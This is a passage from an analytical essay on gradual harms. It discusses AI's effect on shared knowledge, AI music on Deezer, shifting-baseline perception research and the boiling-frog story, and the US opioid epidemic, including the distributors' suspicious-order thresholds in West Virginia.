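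People may notice little at first, because AI advice improves their decisions immediately and the damage to general knowledge comes later. More accurate AI makes people better off in the long run only up to a point. Beyond that point, more accuracy makes them worse off, although each person still has good reason to use the AI. The best level of accuracy may also be close to the level at which general knowledge collapses completely. Under the formulas, it is more than 80 percent of that level where a tipping point exists and people share knowledge extremely well.

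The paper recommends limiting how accurate AI advice can be. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, a society below the tipping point would need a moratorium on AI agents to rebuild its knowledge, then a permanent cap on their accuracy. Better ways of sharing human knowledge would also help, and in the model they have no downside.

### Doubts about the model

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, which determines whether there is a tipping point. An elasticity above 4 seems high for professions such as medicine, where training requirements force people to learn a good deal regardless of the immediate reward. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite medicine as an example of a field where effort is probably less elastic.

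The critique also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. AI has already helped scientists design new proteins, for example. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension of the model where AI generates general knowledge. The dynamics stay the same as long as AI is not a perfect substitute for human learning, but a collapse leaves some general knowledge behind. If AI could produce a lot of it, "collapse" would be a misleading word for the result. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Real societies include older people who can teach what they learned before AI.

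People have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* reasonably treats the long record of such alarms as a reason for doubt. But writing and printing made it easier to share what people had learned, which always helps in the model. An AI agent that solves one person's problem in private doesn't have that effect, so the failure of the earlier predictions is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem.

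AI can also help people share knowledge. Dolezal and colleagues mention translating into languages with little written material, summarising complicated documents, and helping people write in a second language. The AI's design may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model, in which specialised AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning, while replacing them with a single global system made learning worse in at least one respect.

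*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* accepts the central insight that people who use AI sensibly can make everyone else worse off, but rejects the claim that catastrophe is guaranteed. The decline of Stack Overflow shows that people share less in public when AI can help them. The later steps, in which general knowledge shrinks and people lose the motivation to learn, are still inferences from the model.

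### Uploads and listening on Deezer

AI's share of music depends heavily on whether one counts uploads or streams. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts, usually to collect royalties. Across the whole catalogue, 8 percent of streams were fraudulent.

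If a regulator had promised to act when AI music reached half of uploads on any day, it would have had to act in June 2026. A threshold of 10 percent of streams would still not have been met, and if 85 percent of AI streams are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music is less than half a percent of all streams. Even the upload threshold might not have been met if it had been based on a monthly average.

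The relevant number depends on the harm. The number of uploads shows how much material Deezer has to screen, while the number of genuine streams shows how much listening may be shifting from human musicians to AI music. Neither measures whether music is becoming more uniform.

The low listening figure also partly reflects Deezer's policy of keeping AI tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists, according to the company's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). It therefore does not measure how much AI music people would hear without that filter. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) recounts how songs by a band at the centre of a controversy over AI music reached Spotify users' personalised Discover Weekly playlists. A year later, Spotify announced a label for AI-created artist profiles, according to Carman's *Spotify asks artists to disclose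 whether they’re humans or AI* (2026).

Deezer responded when AI tracks passed half of uploads. In July 2026, it announced that it would remove those used for fraud and those nobody had streamed for six months. It acted without a scandal, but it had already been fighting AI fraud for more than a year and has a commercial interest because it sells its detection software to others.

A third indicator, AI music in people's playlists, looks more alarming. Deezer (2026) reported in November that, of more than 53,000 people who had switched to it from other services in October, nearly 57 percent already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In a survey of eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. The two figures cover different groups of people, so they do not show how many listeners are mistaken. The Deezer figure also counts a listener with one AI track among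 hundreds of songs the same as a listener with a library full of them.

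## The boiling-frog objection and how people perceive slow change

Music listeners may have AI tracks in their playlists without having noticed them arrive. The usual image for this kind of failure is a frog in a pan of water. If you drop the frog into boiling water, the story goes, it jumps out, but if you heat the water slowly, it stays until it dies. Applied to gradual harms, the story becomes an objection to the hope that people will respond once things get bad enough:

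- People judge whether something has changed by comparing it with their recent experience.
- A gradual harm is never much worse than it was recently.
- So it never looks like much of a change, however large it has become.
- People act only on what looks like a change.
- So no level of gradual harm will prompt them to act.

This claim goes further than saying that people respond slowly. If it is right, waiting won't help, because year 50 will feel the same as year 5. The popular reply is that the frog story is false, since real frogs jump out as the water heats, and that people also notice gradual change, as Jedlička's machine-breakers and strikers did.

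### What frogs do

The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs in 1869 while searching for the location of the soul. He raised the water from 17.5 to 56 °C in about ten minutes. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed in the water, but an intact frog tried to escape at 25 °C. Three years later, Heinzmann heated the water from about 21 to 37.5 °C over 90 minutes and reported that a normal frog did not try to leave. In 1875, Carl Fratscher heated a frog more slowly, from 20 to 38 °C in 2 hours and 16 minutes, and it stayed until it stopped breathing. When he turned up the flame partway through another run, the frog became agitated and tried to get out. William Sedgwick reviewed these experiments in 1888 and concluded that the results differed because the frogs were heated at different rates.

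Later biologists mostly reject the story. Victor Hutchison, a zoologist who studied how amphibians cope with heat, called it "entirely incorrect". In modern tests, researchers warm the water by about 1 °C a minute, and the frog becomes more and more active until it jumps out, if it can. But this heating rate is more than five times Heinzmann's. Researchers in São Paulo tried slower heating in a dry container, and all 15 normally hydrated bullfrogs left at about the same body temperature, whatever the rate. Their slowest rate was still a little faster than Fratscher's. Baird (2012), in *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety*, states that a frog will try to escape however slowly the water warms, which goes slightly beyond these tests.

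The São Paulo researchers also tested 15 severely dehydrated frogs, and eight stayed in the container and died. This result is a better match than the original story for Bales's worry about harms that weaken the response.

Other animals do respond less to slow heating. UC Santa Barbara's *Adapting to the Heat* describes experiments in which fruit-fly larvae writhed when the temperature rose quickly by 25 °F (about 14 °C). When it rose gradually, far fewer reacted, and those that did reacted at higher temperatures. The biologist Craig Montell and two graduate students traced the difference to a heat-sensing protein that switches itself off almost as soon as it switches on. Fast heating activates the protein faster than it can switch off, while under slow heating the two processes cancel out. Montell thinks frogs may have a similar mechanism, and possibly humans too.

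The boiling-frog story is false at ordinary heating rates and may be true at very slow ones. Either way, it provides little evidence about people, who can read thermometers, keep records and complain to one another. Even if the story is wrong about frogs, voters could still fail to respond to gradual change.

### Two billion posts and the weather

The best evidence about people comes from how they talk about the weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) uses 2.18 billion posts that Twitter users in the continental United States published between March 2014 and November 2016. It counts the posts about weather in each county each week, and compares that week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. Some counties had warmed a lot since then and others hardly at all,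 so the researchers could see whether people who had grown used to unusual temperatures still commented on them.

People mostly stopped commenting on unusual temperatures once they had recurred for several years. In cold conditions, a week 3 °C colder than the old average drew extra comment at first, but no longer did in counties where such cold had returned for more than five years in a row. Comment on hot, humid weeks faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise. The pattern fits the idea that people judge what is normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years ago, giving the most weight to the weather of two to four years ago. A sense of normal that moves with recent experience is called a shifting baseline, a phrase fisheries scientists were using in the 1990s.

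People might have stopped commenting on the weather because they had adapted, by buying warmer coats or air conditioners. To check this, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Uncomfortable temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, even though people had stopped remarking on them.

However, someone may stop posting about the cold because their friends have heard the complaint before, even though they still notice it. The study also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues say that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

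The objection also depends on a link between what feels unusual and what people believe or do. Moore and colleagues offer some initial evidence for this link. Across counties, belief in climate change varied with how far temperatures departed from the recent baseline, even after they controlled for total warming since the 1980s. This evidence comes from a simple regression, and they call for further work.

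### Why the perceived change can stay small for ever

The arithmetic behind the objection is short. Suppose a quantity starts at zero and rises by *g* every year, and people take as normal its average over the last *k* years. In year *t*:

true level = *g* × *t*

normal = *g* × (*t* − (*k* + 1) ÷ 2)

perceived change = true level − normal = *g* × (*k* + 1) ÷ 2

The last line doesn't depend on the year. With a rise of 0.04 a year and a five-year memory, the perceived change is 0.04 × 6 ÷ 2 = 0.12, and it never grows.

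| Year | True rise | What feels normal | Perceived change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 0.12 |

If the baseline gave equal weight to each year from two to eight years ago, the perceived change would rise to 0.20, still a tenth of the true rise by year 50. Random variation can hide a gap that small. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate simulations of a century with high emissions. On average, 26 percent of years were cooler than people would have expected, despite the large warming.

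The same calculation applies to white-collar jobs, which the United States has been losing at about 19,000 a month. If that rate continued, someone with a five-year memory would see about 684,000 fewer jobs than seemed normal, or 2 percent of the total. The gap they saw would stay that size whether the decline lasted ten years or thirty.

But this result holds only if the harm grows by a fixed amount each year. If it grows by 10 percent a year instead, its level is always about 32 percent above the average of the previous five years, and the absolute gap doubles roughly every seven years, so a shifting baseline can't hide the change for long. Even a steady harm becomes noticeable if it speeds up, because the perceived change is proportional to *g*. The objection's second premise, that a gradual harm is never much worse than it was recently, is therefore true only of slow, steady harms, not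 accelerating ones.

The premise that people act only on what looks like a change is also doubtful. A family that can't pay its rent has a reason to act even if it couldn't pay last year either. The bad moods that Moore and colleagues measured suggest that people still feel a harm after they stop treating it as new. The arithmetic also assumes that everyone remembers only the last five years, but a government with a temperature record from 1981 can compare this year with 1981.

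### A lake that freezes or doesn't

If people overlook a slow trend, presenting it differently might help them notice. Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze hard enough for skating most winters and now rarely does. Grace Liu, then a student in Princeton, interviewed residents about the change and wondered whether a lost tradition would strike people more than a rising temperature.

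*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 799 people. According to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, participants read about a fictional town where people skated on the lake every winter. One group then saw a graph of the town's winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. The researchers generated both sets of data to show an equally strong trend.

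People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. Across the experiments, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), enough to put a typical person in the lake group above about 66 percent of the temperature group. Records from five real lakes gave a similar result, with average ratings of 7.8 and 6.7.

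Liu and colleagues think the lake graph works by creating an "illusion" of a sudden shift. In a follow-up experiment, 73 percent of people who saw lake data thought the pattern clearly changed at some point, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. In both groups, people who thought so gave higher ratings. But *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, acknowledges that emotional connection and lower mental effort could also play a role. People associate frozen lakes with skating and hockey, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of yes-or-no data from the effect of caring about the lake.

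It is harder to say whether the lake graph informs or misleads people. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people," because both graphs show the same trend. In *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, Dubey adds that a lake that stops freezing "captures a threshold". This defence is fair, since water freezes at a particular temperature and the town has lost its skating. Jennifer Marlon of Yale told Grist that such graphs can be useful but usually lose complexity and richness.

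The graph leaves some people falsely believing that the change was sudden. Those who saw only lake data also thought the temperature had risen more. Nobody knows the correct rating for the impact on a fictional town, so the experiment can't show whether 7.5 is more accurate than 6.6 or just higher. The graph may therefore correct people's sense of how much has changed, even though it misleads some of them about when it changed.

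For AI, misjudging when a change happened could do damage. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 80 percent of planted errors this year and lose 2 percentage points every year after that. A chart showing whether they caught at least 70 percent would switch from yes to no after six years. With a cut-off of 60 percent, it would switch after eleven. Anyone who took the switch for a real event would look for its cause in that year, and might blame whichever AI model the company had just bought. A catch rate has no natural cut-off like the presence of ice in the lake graph, so the date of the apparent crisis depends on the cut-off chosen by whoever draws the chart.

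Even an honest and striking graph may not change what people do. *Informing the Boiling Frog* measured perceptions and leaves the effect on action to future research.

### Whether gradual change makes people more tolerant

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the experiment that seems to support the objection most directly. In it, 76 people saw photographs of a jar of pennies that always held about $10, and approved or rejected someone's estimate of the contents. Approving meant signing a statement that the estimate was accurate to within 10 percent. Approvers earned more for higher estimates, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check found the estimate too far off. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14, while the other saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to the same level. In the last six rounds, when both groups judged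 identical estimates, people approved 52 percent after the slow rise and 24 percent after the jump.

Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original results. So although the task looks like a small-scale version of oversight, and Gino and Bazerman compared the result to the boiling frog, the paper should carry almost no weight in this argument.

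Research is divided on whether gradual escalation makes people's own misconduct worse. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports that people can behave less ethically when their indiscretions increase gradually, as they find ways to excuse themselves. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports the opposite in four experiments, where people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had worked up to it through minor acts. Neither paper tests whether an observer notices someone else's decline, which matters more for supervising AI.

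In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that people can broaden a category when examples of it become rare. They showed students a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range fell in steps from 50 percent to 6 percent. The students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them of the change or offered them money to stay consistent. When threatening faces became rare, other participants began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, participants began to reject proposals they would have approved earlier.

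People in those experiments went on finding a problem after most of it had gone, but the objection concerns problems that grow. In a further study of 22 students, Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead, and the students became less likely to call a given dot blue. If people judge harms in the same way, they will raise their standard for what counts as harm as a harm spreads, and some cases that would once have shocked them will pass as ordinary. That supports the objection, although a study of 22 students judging the color of dots is weak evidence about politics.

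In another of the experiments, blue dots became rare abruptly instead of gradually, and people's concept of blue widened just as much. Their standards depended on how common blue dots were, and the speed of the change had no detectable effect. Levari and colleagues tested this only for a decrease, but if it also holds for an increase, people could get used to a sudden harm too, once it had lasted a while. A sudden harm would still have the advantage of a short period when everyone agreed that something had happened.

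Levari's result may also apply to people who check AI output. As a system improves and serious errors become rare, reviewers might start to flag trivial ones and feel vigilant while missing the serious ones that remain. But they can only become stricter about work they read, and reviewers who have started to skim will read less of it.

### Noticing, objecting and being able to act

The frog story treats several ways of failing to respond as one. People may not notice that things have got worse. They may notice but not object, because the new state seems normal or other problems seem more urgent. Or they may object but lack the power to change anything.

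The weather evidence suggests that people noticed the change but didn't object to it, rather than that they missed it completely. The temperatures still worsened people's moods, but people stopped remarking on them. Moore's data can't show whether any particular person who stopped had forgotten the old weather or got used to the new. Liu told Grist that Princeton residents "definitely noticed" that they could skate less often, but did not necessarily connect this with climate change. People can therefore notice and regret a loss but demand nothing, because they do not know whom to blame. Others had heard of climate change but cared more about other issues. In a Gallup poll that Grist cites from before the 2024 US election, voters ranked it near the bottom of 22 issues.

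None of these studies tests whether people who object can act on their objections. Participants in the experiments could always press the other button. Kulveit's scenario of gradual disempowerment is mainly about people being unable to act, which could happen even if they clearly saw it coming.

The evidence on AI includes examples of both other failures. Better measurement would have helped the programmers in Dissanayake's study, who did not notice most of the silent defects. The radiation oncology staff in Ehsan's study already knew that their skills were fading, and needed a manager with a reason to act on it.

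Results about weather may not carry over well to AI, and in one respect AI is the worse case. Bad weather is unpleasant whether or not anyone remembers the old climate, and the lasting displeasure that Moore and colleagues found could keep people complaining for years. Many gradual AI harms may produce no displeasure at all. An endoscopist who has become worse at finding growths feels nothing when they miss one, and the Claude users whose conversations showed signs of distorted beliefs rated those conversations more highly than average.

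AI also changes much faster than the climate. By Visokay's estimates, 24 percent of web pages contained AI text in August 2026, compared with an average of very roughly 6 percent over the previous five years. Even someone with a short memory should find that unusual, provided they can tell which pages AI has written. AI is also easier to blame than the weather because named companies develop it.

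Nobody has measured how quickly people's sense of normal adjusts to AI. It may take five years, as with temperature, or a few months, and it may differ between losing a job and losing a habit of checking. Some people will have no earlier baseline. A radiologist who trains with AI from the first day, for example, can't compare it with their own experience of reading scans without it, so they could learn that something had declined only from records someone else had kept.

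## The American opioid epidemic

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, kept records of overdose deaths in the United States. Opioids are a family of drugs, including morphine, oxycodone, heroin and fentanyl, that relieve pain, can cause addiction and, in an overdose, can stop a person breathing. By the CDC's count, they killed 8,050 Americans in 1999 and 47,600 in 2017. That is an average rise of about 10 percent a year, which should have been too fast for a shifting baseline to hide for long. Many people did notice, but the federal government declared a public health emergency only in October 2017, about twenty years after the epidemic began.

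### Three waves of deaths

| Year | Opioid overdose deaths | Why the year matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,050 | Start of the CDC's series |
| 2017 | 47,600 | Federal emergency declaration |
| 2022 | 81,806 | Peak |
| 2024 | 54,045 | Latest final count |
| 2025 | 44,564 | Latest full year (provisional) |

KFF, a health policy research organisation, gives the 2024 count in *Opioid Overdose Deaths* (2026), and the CDC gives the 2025 estimate in *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). The 2025 toll is only 6 percent lower than in the year of the emergency declaration, but it counts as good news because deaths had peaked above 80,000. The national total also obscures local increases. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports that deaths from all drugs fell 12 percent, while reported deaths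 rose in 430 counties.

*Understanding the Epidemic*, a CDC page, divides the epidemic up to 2017 into three waves. The first began in the 1990s, when drug companies assured doctors that patients would not become addicted to opioid painkillers, and doctors prescribed more of them. The best known of these drugs is OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone that Purdue Pharma launched in 1996. Because the pills came from licensed doctors and pharmacies, a rise in prescriptions could look like better treatment of pain.

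Heroin deaths began to climb in 2010, as some people who were dependent on pills switched to heroin. Prescribing peaked in 2012 and then fell, so an official who tracked only prescriptions would have thought the problem was shrinking while total deaths kept rising.

The third wave, illicit fentanyl, began around 2013. Traffickers turned to it because it is more potent than heroin, easier to make in bulk and cheaper to smuggle, according to *The Opioid Epidemic in the United States* by SHADAC, a health data centre at the University of Minnesota. Many people took it unknowingly, in heroin or in counterfeit pills. Deaths could rise even if no more people used drugs, because each dose was more dangerous.

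The overdose death counts have gaps. The CDC's *Opioid Data Analysis and Resources* notes that 8 percent of overdose death certificates in 2018 named no specific drug, and that many of the people who died had several drugs in their bodies, so the figures for prescription opioids are probably too low. SHADAC says the country's outdated system for recording deaths makes a new drug threat hard to measure until it has become a crisis.

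### Early signals and what followed

The warnings began long before the emergency. Several of the warnings described below appear in *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's investigation of opioid sales in West Virginia. The report also examines the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which licenses everyone who handles controlled drugs.

| Date | Who saw it | Signal | What followed |
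|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | Art Van Zee, a doctor in rural Virginia | Patients addicted to OxyContin | He complained to Purdue and petitioned for a recall, but the drug stayed on sale |
| 2000–01 | Medical examiners | The DEA judged from their autopsy reports that OxyContin was a verified or likely factor in 464 deaths | Purdue replied that most of the dead had taken other drugs too |
| July 2001 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Reports of abuse | A stronger warning on the label, which also lost a claim that slow release was believed to reduce abuse |
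| 2002 | Justice Department's inspector general | The DEA was doing too little about prescription drugs | Four years later, the DEA had two investigators for such cases in West Virginia |
| May 2007 | Federal prosecutors | A Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading people about OxyContin's risk of addiction | The company and three executives paid $634.5 million, nobody went to prison, and sales continued |
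| 2011 | CDC | It called painkiller overdoses an "epidemic" | The DEA's emergency suspensions fell from 58 that fiscal year to five in 2015 |

Most of these signals got a narrow response. The guilty plea comes closest to a triggering event, since it had a date, a culprit and a crime, but it dealt only with how one company had marketed one drug. Many of the pills then flooding West Virginia contained hydrocodone, a different opioid, and came from other manufacturers.

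The last row covers emergency suspensions, which let the DEA immediately stop a doctor, pharmacy or distributor from handling controlled drugs. Strangely, the agency used them less and less after the CDC had declared an epidemic. Its lawyers had begun to demand more evidence before approving a case, and prosecutors often asked the agency to wait while they prepared criminal charges. The DEA's chief administrative judge noticed the decline in 2013 and wrote about it in a quarterly report.

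### How a pharmacy's monthly threshold worked

Distributors buy drugs from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies. Three companies, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, control about 85 percent of the American supply. A 1971 regulation requires every distributor to run a system that detects suspicious orders and to tell the local DEA office when it discovers one. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. In 2007, the DEA reminded distributors that a monthly list of large orders they had already shipped did not satisfy this rule.

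No regulation required a numerical threshold or specified one. Many distributors set their own, limiting the number of doses from one family of drugs that a pharmacy could buy in a month. When an order reached the threshold, the company was supposed to hold it and ask why. It could then release the order, or cancel it and report it to the DEA.

Distributors chose the number in very different ways. In 2007, McKesson picked 8,000 doses a month for every customer, which was close to the DEA's estimate that a typical American pharmacy dispensed about 88,000 doses of hydrocodone a year, or 7,300 a month. H.D. Smith, a smaller distributor, sorted its customers into ten classes by sales in 2008 and set the number for each drug family at three times the class's average purchases. Cardinal considered a pharmacy's size and type, as well as past orders across Cardinal's customers.

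A threshold based on recent purchases has a shifting baseline. Suppose the average pharmacy in a class buys 10,000 doses a month and the threshold is three times the average, or 30,000. If purchases grow by 20 percent a year and the company recalculates annually, after five years the average will be about 25,000 and the threshold about 75,000. A pharmacy that grew along with the others would never set off an alarm. The regulation has the same weakness, because it defines a suspicious order partly by comparison with a normal one.

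### Williamson, West Virginia

Williamson had 3,191 residents. Over ten years, distributors shipped 20.8 million opioid pills to its pharmacies, or about 6,500 for each resident. At the start of June 2008, Cardinal's threshold for one of those pharmacies, Hurley Drug Company, was 10,000 doses of hydrocodone a month. Cardinal raised it to 27,000 on 9 June, then to 37,500, 45,000 and 54,000, and on 23 June to 155,000. The House Energy and Commerce Committee found no document explaining any of the five increases, and Cardinal told the committee that its staff had considered "the totality of the circumstances".

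The new threshold was about 21 times what a typical American pharmacy dispensed. It was also three times Hurley's average monthly purchases from Cardinal in 2009, and 14 times the average for 2010. As far as the documents show, the pharmacy never reached it. Hurley had a clean record on hydrocodone for almost three years because Cardinal had set the threshold so far above the pharmacy's purchases.

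Cardinal had another reason to review the threshold in September 2008, when it learned that two pharmacists in Kentucky were refusing to fill prescriptions from Katherine Hoover, a Williamson doctor whose patients used Hurley. One of them had seen lines of people waiting outside Hoover's office. Cardinal did not reconsider the threshold until March 2011, when it was about to become Hurley's main supplier and staff expected the pharmacy to need a higher one. They checked the pharmacy's records, found an average of about 51,000 doses a month, and cut the threshold to 66,501 the next day.

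Another Cardinal customer, Family Discount Pharmacy in Mount Gay-Shamrock (population 1,779), got its threshold raised repeatedly by asking. In June 2008 it faxed Cardinal to say that Hoover was writing more prescriptions. Cardinal raised the threshold to 70,000 that day and to 75,000 two days later. In later requests, the pharmacy cited the closure of a nearby pharmacy and poor service at others, and the committee found no sign that Cardinal checked. By January 2010 the threshold was 150,005. That spring, a Cardinal consultant wrote that the company had been "at risk of losing Family Discount as a customer" because Cardinal's system kept interrupting orders.

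Cardinal could have asked who was writing the prescriptions, as H.D. Smith did. H.D. Smith found in 2009 that Hoover wrote 51 percent of Family Discount's hydrocodone prescriptions.

McKesson's threshold failed in a simpler way, because the company kept shipping far more than it allowed. In 2007, McKesson supplied the Sav-Rite pharmacy in Kermit, a town of 406 people, with an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, more in one day than the threshold allowed in a month. McKesson's staff flagged the pharmacy in May, and in June its lawyer told the DEA that the company had made initial inquiries about all its customers except chain pharmacies and veterans' hospitals. McKesson kept supplying Sav-Rite until November, and by the committee's estimate it shipped about two million more doses in the meantime. Its written policy did not yet require staff to block orders above the threshold, so strictly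 speaking the threshold was not a trigger for stopping shipments. The company began blocking such orders in 2008, but did not send the DEA a suspicious order report about any West Virginia pharmacy until August 2013.

### What one distributor could not see

Even a well-enforced threshold covered only one company's sales. H.D. Smith had no thresholds in 2007, when Tug Valley Pharmacy, about four blocks from Hurley, increased its monthly hydrocodone purchases from 19,100 doses to 224,400 between July and November. In 2008, H.D. Smith introduced thresholds that held the pharmacy below 50,000. It also reported 93 suspicious orders to the DEA and said it did not ship them. This was roughly how the system was meant to work. But a smaller rival, Miami-Luken, increased its shipments to Tug Valley by 350 percent between 2008 and 2009. Its chairman later said employees had judged orders by "one's feeling".

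Only the DEA could add up the sales, because manufacturers and distributors had to report their roughly 90 million transactions a year to it. For most of the period, it used these records to strengthen cases it had already opened, not to look for new ones, which it blamed on technical limits and errors in the data. It never issued an emergency suspension against Tug Valley.

The West Virginia cases are extreme, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee warns that they may not represent the distributors' conduct elsewhere. A missing document does not prove that nobody checked. Counting pills per resident also exaggerates the problem, because rural pharmacies serve people from miles around. A comparison with nearby pharmacies is fairer, and it still reflects badly on the distributors. They sent the Kermit pharmacy more than 13 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone between 2006 and 2012,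 while four Rite Aid pharmacies in the same area each received 1.5 to 2.7 million over eleven years.

Distributors argued, according to a statement at a U.S. House of Representatives (2018) hearing, that they did not create demand and simply filled orders for prescriptions that licensed doctors had written. Doctors and pharmacies do share the blame, but the law gave distributors a separate duty to look for suspicious orders. Distributors would not have needed thresholds if they could rely entirely on their customers' licences.

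### Why so many deaths did not focus attention

Opioids killed about 130 Americans a day in 2017. If 130 people had died in a plane crash, investigators would have arrived within hours. The opioid victims died separately, in homes and cars across the country, and each death went into a local record. No single death suddenly revealed a problem with opioids the way a crash can reveal a problem with an aircraft.

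The public could also blame the dead. In a study the committee cites, Aron Hall and colleagues examined overdose deaths in West Virginia in 2006. They linked 63 percent to diversion, the movement of drugs out of legitimate medical channels, and found that 21 percent of the dead showed signs of collecting prescriptions from several doctors. Such facts made it easy to blame the deaths on crime or personal weakness. Purdue encouraged that view. Richard Sackler, then its president, wrote in a 2001 email that the company should "hammer on the abusers in every way possible".

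One death did lead to a federal law. Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old Californian, died in 2001 after buying hydrocodone from an online pharmacy with a prescription from a doctor he had never met. In October 2008, Congress passed an act named after him that required at least one in-person examination and effectively outlawed such websites. The act did nothing about physical pharmacies like Hurley, whose threshold Cardinal had raised fifteenfold four months earlier. Haight's case suggests that stigma and scattering mattered, since Congress acted when the victim was sympathetic and the supplier was obvious. But it is only one case, and the law still took seven years.

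The companies that knew most about where the pills were going profited from them. The three largest distributors sent West Virginia more than 900 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone between 2005 and 2016. In 2016, with the industry's support, Congress made it harder for the DEA to issue emergency suspensions.

### What finally moved policy

In December 2016, Eric Eyre of the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* reported that distributors had shipped 780 million doses of the two drugs to West Virginia over six years, during which 1,728 people in the state fatally overdosed on them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee opened its investigation in May 2017 and credited press reports, including the newspaper's, with drawing its attention to the shipments. The DEA had held the underlying sales data for years, but Eyre made a total public and linked it to particular small towns. Those towns became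 a symbol of the problem, so they could count as a focusing event under Kingdon's broad definition, though not under Birkland's narrower one, which requires a sudden event.

The cause of the October 2017 emergency declaration is less clear. Fentanyl was pushing deaths up sharply, life expectancy was falling, and opioids had been an issue in the 2016 presidential campaign. In 2018, Congress passed the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act, which wrote the duty to report suspicious orders into statute. By then the leading cause of overdose deaths was illicit fentanyl, which no pharmacy threshold could stop.

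More than half a million people have died of opioid overdoses since the declaration, and annual deaths began a sustained fall only in 2023. KFF lists wider access to treatment and overdose-reversal drugs among the possible reasons, along with signs of weaker fentanyl in counterfeit pills, but concludes that nobody can identify a single cause. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) also draws parallels with COVID and homicide. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the late response worked.

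### When the response did harm

Some attempts to reduce the supply of pills hurt people who depended on them. In 2010, Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush and inject. Misuse of the drug fell, but heroin deaths later rose faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common, which suggests that some users switched to heroin, a more dangerous drug.

Thresholds could also hurt patients. In 2015, the DEA said it had repeatedly told distributors that arbitrary thresholds are inappropriate and "negatively impact legitimate patients". A pharmacy near a hospice or a surgical centre may have good reason to order far more opioids than average, and a distributor that refuses to make exceptions will leave some people in pain.

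In 2016, the CDC advised doctors treating chronic pain to avoid raising opioid doses to the equivalent of 90 milligrams or more of morphine a day, or to justify the decision carefully. The guideline was voluntary, but some insurers, states and clinics treated the number as a strict limit, and some doctors cut the doses of patients who had taken more than that for years. In April 2019, the FDA warned that sudden reductions had led to withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide.

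Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied about 113,000 American patients on stable, high opioid doses. After doctors began reducing doses, there were 9.3 overdoses for every 100 patients followed for a year, compared with 5.5 when doses were not falling. Mental health crises were more than twice as common. The researchers adjusted for many signs of risk, but doctors may still have reduced doses for patients who were already in trouble, so the study can't show that the reductions caused the whole difference. In 2022, the CDC removed the 90-milligram figure from its main recommendations and warned against using its guidance as an inflexible standard.

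## Antimicrobial resistance

Unlike opioid painkillers, which mainly endanger the people who take them, antibiotics usually help the patient, and much of the harm falls on other people later. In a large population of bacteria, a few may carry a gene that lets them survive a particular drug. When the drug kills the rest, the survivors multiply, spread to other people and sometimes pass the gene to other species of bacteria. The drug then no longer cures infections it used to cure. This is called antimicrobial resistance, a term that also covers resistance in viruses, fungi and parasites.

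A single antimicrobial prescription adds almost nothing to resistance, and withholding it could kill the patient, so a doctor weighing the two will usually prescribe. Together, these decisions have gradually made the drugs less effective for everyone. Resistance is a standard example of a creeping crisis. It seldom produces a recognisable event, because a death from a resistant infection looks much like a death from any other infection.

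### Deaths that certificates miss

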